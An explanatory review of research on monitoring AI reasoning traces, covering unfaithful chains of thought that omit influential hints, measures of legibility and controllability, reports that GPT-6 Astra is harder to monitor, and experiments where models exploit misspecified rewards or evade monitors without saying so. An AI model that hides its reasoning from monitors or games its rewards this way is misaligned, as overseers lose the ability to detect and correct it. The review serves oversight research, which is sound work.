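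Other experiments suggest that content matters in ordinary reasoning models. Bogdan and colleagues found sentences that changed the final answer when they were replaced with sentences of different meaning, and Liao and colleagues greatly reduced accuracy by changing a number in an earlier conclusion. But the maze experiments are a reason not to assume that a trace is meaningful just because the model needs it to perform well. Researchers have to test each model, and probably each kind of task, to learn whether the content matters.

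A model's activations also record more than the content of its reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) trained classifiers to tell a model's own reasoning from a paraphrase with the same meaning, and their accuracy reached 0.996 in the later layers. Some of this is unsurprising, since activations encode wording as well as meaning. But a method that groups steps by their activations could separate two steps that express the same idea because only one is in the model's usual style.

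### Hints that a model uses but doesn't mention

A trace can be meaningful and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers usually test for this with planted hints. The faithfulness rate is the share of traces that acknowledge the hint, among cases where the hint changed the model's answer.

In 2023, before reasoning models were common, Miles Turpin and co-authors found that a bias in the prompt could strongly influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested two reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in its prompts in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

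*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion, a visual pattern or information the model shouldn't have had. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to someone's opinion (53.9%).

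The higher rates don't necessarily mean that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the models, hints and judges all differed. Young's comparison of regular expressions with a language-model judge showed that the choice of judge alone can greatly change the result.

Chance also affects these rates. The study had 41,832 runs (12 models × 498 questions × 7 conditions), so each model apparently answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A model can change its answer between two such runs even if the hint didn't influence it. Suppose a hint sways a model on 100 questions and the model acknowledges it every time, but on 25 others the model switches to the hinted option by chance and doesn't mention the hint. Its measured acknowledgment rate would be 80% instead of 100%. OpenAI's tests avoid this by running each question many times and estimating how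 many answers the hint caused.

A model can also mention a hint in its chain of thought but leave it out of the final answer the user sees, so *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searches the two separately. A log that keeps only the answer would make the model look less open about the hint than it was.

When a trace leaves out a hint that influenced the answer, methods that depend on the text have little evidence of it. The labels might show a normal sequence of recalled facts, calculations and a conclusion. An embedding could place the trace near honest ones with the same argument and answer. A dependency graph drawn from the text would have no edge from the hint to the answer. A language-model monitor's only evidence would be a possible mismatch between the working and the answer. Rerunning the question without the hint would reveal its influence, but someone would first have to suspect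 that part of the prompt.

### When the model needs its reasoning

A model may not mention a hint because it can often use the hint without writing anything. Scott Emmons and co-authors argued in 2025 that the known failures came from cases where the model didn't need a chain of thought and could have settled on an answer internally before writing a justification. They argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model has to write it out to reach the answer. In their experiments, models that needed to reason in text had great difficulty evading a monitor.

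In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) object that a model may need the reasoning for one part of a task but not for the property being monitored. They replace the single distinction with four levels, each stricter than the one before. The examples are adapted from their own, which involve a coding agent. A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, which produces one token.

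| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the model may not need the chain of thought for its answer | Both the task and the cheat are simple, such as storing a test's expected outputs |
| 1 | The model needs the chain of thought to reach its answer | The agent works through a hard task before finding that it can't solve it, then stores the outputs without further planning |
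| 2 | The model can't process the monitored property separately from the chain of thought | The option of cheating influences the work at several points, but no passes deal specifically with it |
| 3.m | The model must spend at least *m* consecutive forward passes mainly on the property | The cheat is complicated and takes *m* passes to plan |

Storing three answers in a date parser would be Level 0. Sabotage that needs a long plan of its own would be Level 3.m, with a large *m*.

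To find failures at Level 1, the researchers needed problems that models can't solve without reasoning. They used two sets of medical cases, one with 10 thyroid conditions and one with 48 possible diagnoses, and a task of working out which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. They removed one fact at a time, such as a patient's age, and measured how often the model still gave the correct answer. As with hints, the difference in accuracy gives the minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced. A language model then judged what share of the traces with correct answers used the fact in reasoning, rather than just repeating it from the prompt. The monitorability score is this share divided by the minimum share, capped at 1 as in the hint tests. If a patient's age influenced at least 20% of correct answers but only 1% of their traces use it, the score is 0.05.

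This test is stricter than the usual hint experiment because the fact has to raise accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, and the model must have less than a 1% chance of answering correctly when it has to answer immediately. The experimenters sampled up to 1,000 traces per condition to choose suitable cases and another 1,000 to calculate the score, for the same reason that OpenAI splits its runs.

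Qwen3-8B's clearest failures were in the thyroid cases. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note querying whether the patient was taking the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never showed either influence, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also scored well below 1 on the other medical task. The model could hardly ever give these answers without reasoning, so the traces weren't simply justifications for answers it already had.

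The influence could still have entered at the last moment. The model might work through the laboratory results in writing, for example, and then adjust its conclusion for the patient's sex in a single pass. To test for this, Bürger and colleagues made the following change:

1. Generate a trace from a prompt without the fact.
2. Find the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes.
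3. Add the fact to the prompt, but keep the trace and the activations stored for it exactly as they were.
4. Make the model answer at that point, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes.

The fact can now affect only the last step. The resulting change was about 7% of the fact's total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2.

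A variation of this experiment kept only the words of the trace and let the model recompute its activations with the fact in the prompt. The effect of the thyroxine note rose from 14% to 22% of the total, while the effect of sex barely changed, at 8%. This suggests that the same words can carry different information depending on the prompt, which a reader can't see from a text log. These tests used only 13 and 14 cases, all from one diagnosis, so the percentages are imprecise.

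Bürger and colleagues suggest three explanations. The fact might slightly bias many steps towards one diagnosis. The model might use it implicitly, for example by comparing a result with the normal range for women without saying so. Or the model might reason about the fact internally without writing this down. Their experiments can't distinguish between these, but the difference matters for monitoring. A doctor who uses the right range for a woman might not mention her sex either, and a reader who has the patient's record could work out what happened.

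The score counts all three as failures because it treats any fact with a large enough effect as one the trace should mention. It also doesn't penalize mentioning too much, so a model that claimed to use every fact would get a perfect score. Forcing an immediate answer may make the reasoning seem more necessary than it is, since these models usually reason before answering and may do unusually badly when they can't. The tests used only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

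Even so, the results are strong evidence against assuming that necessary reasoning is always monitorable. They don't contradict the experiments by Emmons and co-authors, which Bürger and colleagues think very likely reached Level 3.m. Bürger's group expects, though it hasn't tested this, that reasoning becomes monitorable at that level if *m* is large enough, training hasn't penalised what the model writes, and the model has little control over its chain of thought.

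At Levels 1 and 2, a monitor could interpret every step correctly and still miss a fact's influence. If the patient's sex changes which normal range the model applies, a labeller would correctly mark the comparison as a calculation or a recalled fact. An embedding would record a comparison with a normal range, and a language model would classify the argument as medically sound. The influence shows up in how often the model reaches a diagnosis over many runs, and the researchers say they can't tell whether it affected any particular trace. Comparing large groups of traces with and without a fact could detect it, but their experiments took about 5,000 GPU hours.

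### What a weaker reader can follow

Reasoning that contains everything relevant is useful only if the monitor can follow it. When Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a model grade reasoning traces for legibility, traces from current models scored close to the maximum. But a capable grader may fill in missing steps without noticing, and the monitor in use may be a much smaller model.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore define legibility by how easily a weaker model can work with a stronger model's reasoning. Their measure, transfer utility, depends on whether the weaker model can finish the work:

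1. Take a trace in which the strong model reached the correct answer.
2. Cut it after the first few steps, then after progressively more.
3. Give each partial trace to a weak model, and let it write up to 1,024 tokens to complete the solution.
4. Average the weak model's accuracy over all the cuts.

If the weak model is right 30% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the score is 60%. The researchers used Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B as weak models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

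A trace could score well by giving away the answer at the start. A second measure therefore records where in the trace the weak model first succeeds, and calculates how evenly these points are spread:

evenness = −Σ h(x) ln h(x) / ln *n*,

where h(x) is the share of traces in which the first success falls in section x, and *n* is the number of sections. If every first success falls in the same section, the result is 0. If they are spread equally over all the sections, it is 1.

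The next table ranks the models by the main measure and by trace length. A rank of 1 means the most useful or the shortest traces.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
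| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

According to the abstract, the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for legibility. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking has the third-highest accuracy and the most useful traces, so accurate models can be legible. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the ranks in the table give only about −0.17, which is no real evidence of a trend among 12 models.

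Length is much more closely related to the score, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this may come from repetition. Reasoning models often reach the answer early and then keep checking it, so a weak model shown a trace cut off after that point may only need to copy the answer. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. Copying therefore seems to explain only part of the result.

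They then tested whether more legible traces are easier to monitor. A weak model had to decide whether a trace was correct. Some faulty traces contained natural mistakes, while in others a larger model had inserted a wrong answer and carried it through to the end. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini judged traces with higher precision when they came from models with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. After adjusting for length, these fell to 0.84 and 0.48.

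The monitor's F1 on GPT-OSS-120B's traces was 0.83 for inserted errors but only 0.47 for natural ones. On Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces, it was 0.93 for inserted errors and 0.80 for natural ones. On the logic questions, transfer utility correlated with higher precision but not with higher recall. On the science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, probably because a small model can't check a chemistry claim without the relevant facts. The researchers caution that a correlation doesn't show that making traces more legible would improve monitoring.

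Condensed traces can also be a problem for other methods. If a model combines a plan, a calculation and a check in one short step, a single label or embedding can't separate them. A language-model monitor might wrongly flag a skipped step as an error, which would be consistent with the lower precision. Asking for longer traces wouldn't necessarily help, because false alarms accumulate with length.

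These weak readers were all language models, and people may not find the same traces easy to follow. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which the long traces of DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. In another of their studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was correct. So a reviewer who finds the coding agent's explanation easy to follow should still try the parser on a fourth date.

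## How training and model design change what can be read

A model's design and training affect how much its reasoning trace reveals and how easily a reader can follow it. A monitor that works well on one model may therefore fail on its successor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that read traces from Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. When both models' traces were short, the monitor did worse on Astra's, mostly because of where it drew the line between cheating and honest work. The models' wording also contributed. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't treat this as necessarily deliberate, but a rubric that suits blunt wording may need changing for a model that writes more mildly.

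A successor model may also write down less of its reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheating when a trace is present, and the new model leaves 30% of its traces empty. The monitor now catches 0.7 × 80% = 56% of cheating, although it is just as accurate on the traces that remain. An operator would not notice the drop without retesting the monitor.

### Measuring control over the chain of thought

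Controllability is how well a model can change its chain of thought when instructed to. Developers would like it to be low, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't easily disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, more than 13,000 tasks that measure controllability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain keyword or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

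OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* includes that model among the 13, but it was about a year old by then. OpenAI's lower maximum covers "current" frontier models, which may explain the difference.

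The models did understand the instructions. The Decoder reports that they complied in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases when the same kind of instruction applied to their final output. They also flagged their own failures. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it, partly because each added sentence is another chance to fail. If each sentence has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others, a 20-sentence trace has an 82% chance of complying throughout, while a 200-sentence trace has only a 13% chance. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. The score of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Such training often makes traces longer, so length may account for some of that fall.

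OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also said it didn't know why controllability scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it began reporting them for each new model as an early warning.

### The change in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, the scores were much higher. OpenAI measured its own models on question-answering tasks and compared traces of similar length. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra separately.

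| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (UK AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two sets of controllability scores aren't directly comparable, but both show a large rise. The last row shows the estimated difficulty, expressed as a length of time, of competition problems the model can solve 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate Astra's figure.

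Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened in OLMo. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's account leaves out the pretraining data, which may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

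Monitorability also fell. With a monitor that read only the chain of thought, Astra's average g-mean² was lower than Sol's at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces and left more of them empty or nearly empty. When the traces were long, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, which involved health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent reason in its trace. This resembles the failures that Bürger and colleagues found, where a fact influences the reasoning without appearing in it.

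A monitor given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In other environments, OpenAI traced the difference to the monitor's mistakes on Sol's runs. Giving the monitor everything did not make up for Astra's weaker reasoning traces, and it generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol.

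UK AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of the earlier models and contained more unclear phrases, although a reader could generally understand it. Outside users normally see summaries instead of the raw reasoning. In UK AISI's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. In the company's other alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

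Other developers report smaller changes, in statements collected by Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Anthropic found slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon once it adjusted for length, but it also described Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, so monitorability can fall without a rise in controllability. The decline seems to have continued at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company reports GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

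### Whether control predicts monitorability

*The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor depends on the kind of control and on the monitoring test.

The study used eight control tasks. Six asked the model to add something to its reasoning, such as a number before each sentence, or to change its style, such as by writing in Spanish. The other two asked it to leave out either a particular word or the first person. Models that were good at one of the first six tasks tended to be good at the other five, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. Scores on the two omission tasks were also correlated, at 0.74. Between the two groups, the average correlation was −0.29, so a single controllability score combines abilities that may have little to do with each other.

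The clearest contrast with monitorability came from physics questions, where the monitor had to identify which theorems the model used.

| Monitoring test | Adding and restyling (six tasks) | Omitting a word | Avoiding the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics theorems | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Hints on science questions | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

A positive correlation means that models with more control were easier to monitor. The negative correlations in the last two columns make sense, because the ability to leave something out is closer to what a model would need to conceal a plan. But on Scruples, which tests whether a model adapts its answer to please the user, all eight correlations were positive, and on two other tests most were weak.

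These results are only suggestive. With 12 models, a rank correlation has to be at least about 0.59 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the negative values in the table is that large. The study also included 48 such comparisons, of which two or three would pass that threshold by chance. On several tests, nearly all the models scored close to the top or the bottom, so small errors could change their ranking.

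A low score can also result from a model's habits. Without instructions, Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" almost every time, and the instruction to write in capitals barely changed this. Tasks that set a rule from the first word therefore partly measure whether a model can drop its usual opening. A model wouldn't need to do that to leave a plan out of the middle of a trace, so low scores on these tasks are less reassuring than they appear.

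### Computation between written tokens

Control matters less if the model doesn't need to write its reasoning. Opaque serial depth is the amount of sequential computation a model can do without writing anything down. Computation is sequential when each operation needs the result of the one before, so a model can do many operations in parallel without adding to its depth.

The number of layers in a standard transformer limits how many computational steps it can do in sequence before it writes a token. Korbak and colleagues base their argument for monitoring on this limit. A longer prompt doesn't raise it, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel.

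A developer can raise the limit by changing the design. The next table uses an invented model with 60 layers and counts each pass through a layer as one unit of depth.

| Design | Longest chain of computation without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 |
| The same layers run four times for each token | 4 × 60 = 240 |
| Latent reasoning, with ten vectors fed back before the model writes | 11 × 60 = 660 |

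The second design is called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. It still writes a chain of thought, so a text log would look normal, but the model can do four times as much unseen computation before each token. Adding layers to a standard model has a similar effect, although each new layer needs its own parameters.

OpenAI recently changed its model architecture to allow longer computation before each token of the chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique improved Astra's performance but leaves less of the model's thinking visible. Other press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

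A model's depth sets an upper limit on how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. Training determines how much of that capacity the model uses, so two models with the same design can differ greatly in what they can do this way. Greater depth matters most for behaviour that takes a lot of planning, because it may let a model work out in one pass what an earlier model had to write down.

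### Four influences on what a model writes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. Its two proxies for monitorability are controllability and how well a model reasons without a chain of thought.

Pretraining and architecture affected the first. Models reasoned better without writing when their base model had a lower perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

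perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln p(token *t* | earlier tokens) ).

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers lower perplexity with larger models and more or better data, so this loss of monitorability could come with ordinary progress. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought.

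Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase the second proxy, controllability. The reinforcement learning result agrees with what OpenAI saw in Astra but not with the fall in OLMo, so the effect of reinforcement learning must depend on the model or the details of the training. The data result partly supports the complaint that OpenAI's earlier explanation ignored data. However, the study covered text written by models, not text about monitoring them, so it doesn't confirm the suspicion about the latter.

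Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that the two together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem silently, and may never use its ability to follow instructions about its reasoning to hide anything. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

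Cost also pushes developers towards shorter traces. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation. A company that serves millions of requests would pay for that extra computation on each one.

### When the reward differs from the request

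Researchers have long warned against rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model may learn to stop mentioning a bad plan without giving it up. OpenAI has a policy against this but found that it had accidentally done it to some models. It concluded from its own analysis that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

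A reward based only on the output can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models on three tasks. For each, they trained one copy with a reward that matched the request and another with a reward that favoured something else. Both copies received the same prompts, so the monitor couldn't find the problem by looking for a planted cue. The table shows the range across the three models that learned from the wrong reward.

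| Task | What the request asked for | What the wrong reward favoured | Share of outputs that exploited it | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed it | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | Score two responses that people had rated equal | Prefer the one from a Gemini model | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Pass some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

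On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the wrong reward. In the writing task, a model might produce a response three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit.

The title says that the wrong reward degrades monitorability, but the experiment can't show much of a decline. The copies trained with the right reward almost never exceeded the word limit or favoured Gemini, so there was almost no baseline misbehaviour for a monitor to detect. The results do show that a model can learn a behaviour from its reward without learning to write about it. The coding scores also varied greatly between training runs, and a program could catch breaches of the word limit just by counting words. The judging task is the most worrying of the three, because a biased score looks much like an honest one.

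The results also show that controllability is a limited warning sign. Two of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, were among those that scored at most 15.4% on CoT-Control. Unless training with the wrong reward greatly increased their control over their reasoning, that reasoning became misleading even though they had little control over it.

### Training models to say more

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward:

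1. During training, collect outputs that received different rewards.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the reward seems to favour.
3. Keep the description that most helps an untrained copy of the model earn the reward.
4. Add this description to the prompts and train the model on them.

The model then learns to mention the reward in its reasoning. In the coding task, one trace included "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 percentage points on one version of g-mean² and 42 on the other. The averages before the change were 0.13 and 0.17, so even the larger gain would leave the score at about 0.6. The method makes the behaviour visible but doesn't remove it, and telling a model to pursue a bad reward could have side effects.

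Anwar and colleagues, whose information-theoretic analysis of monitoring appears earlier, propose a more general approach, which is to reward reasoning that is informative about the output. For a prompt *x*, a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*, one can write the extra reward as

r = ln π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − ln π(*o* | *x*),

where π is the model's probability of the output with and without the chain of thought. Averaged over many samples, this is the conditional mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*). If the coding agent's trace raises the probability of its edit from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the agent would have made the same edit anyway, the reward is close to zero. Nobody has to label which behaviour is bad, so a developer can use it on any task.

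The reward has the same weakness as the measure it is based on, since a trace that contains a draft of the edit would score well. Because the probabilities come from the model itself, a private shorthand would score as well as plain English. A developer could calculate the probabilities with a different model, which would favour wording that others can follow, but any reward for the text pushes the model towards text that scores well.

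### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Outsiders can't follow these changes unless developers report them. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose one indicator for each, chosen from 21 candidates. They compared these indicators with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026.

| Condition | Proposed indicator | What it concerns | Current practice |
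|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces and details of the architecture for qualified outsiders | The model and its text | Some developers have shared raw traces with the evaluator METR |
| People can read it | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | The text | All three report some evidence; Google DeepMind uses this measure |
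| It reflects the model's actual computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | The text | No developer reports a full set |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that it misses | The monitor | All three report results, from different tests |
| Reading the text adds something to watching actions | Difference between monitors with and without the text | The monitor, and what the text gives it | All three report comparisons, from different tests |

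The third indicator needs several tests because faithfulness can fail in different ways. The proposed tests include planting hints, changing the content of the trace, and paraphrasing it. If the exact wording carries information that a reader can't see, paraphrasing should lower the model's performance.

The last two indicators describe the monitor, but they also depend on the text it reads. If a monitor misses more harmful behaviour after a model update, the new model may be writing less, or the monitor's rubric may no longer suit the model's wording. Davies and Bearman suggest looking for the earliest condition that has failed. For Astra, that would mean checking how much it can do without writing before trying to improve the monitor.

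A shrinking difference in scores between monitors with and without the text is also ambiguous, because the text may have become less useful or monitoring actions may have become more effective. Astra's results showed both changes, so a developer would have to publish each monitor's score as well as the difference.

Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game and partly so that developers can adopt better methods. As a result, numbers from different developers aren't comparable, and outsiders often can't reproduce them. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that evaluators with deeper access repeat their audit. They also acknowledge that disclosure may not be enough to preserve monitorability, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model anyway.
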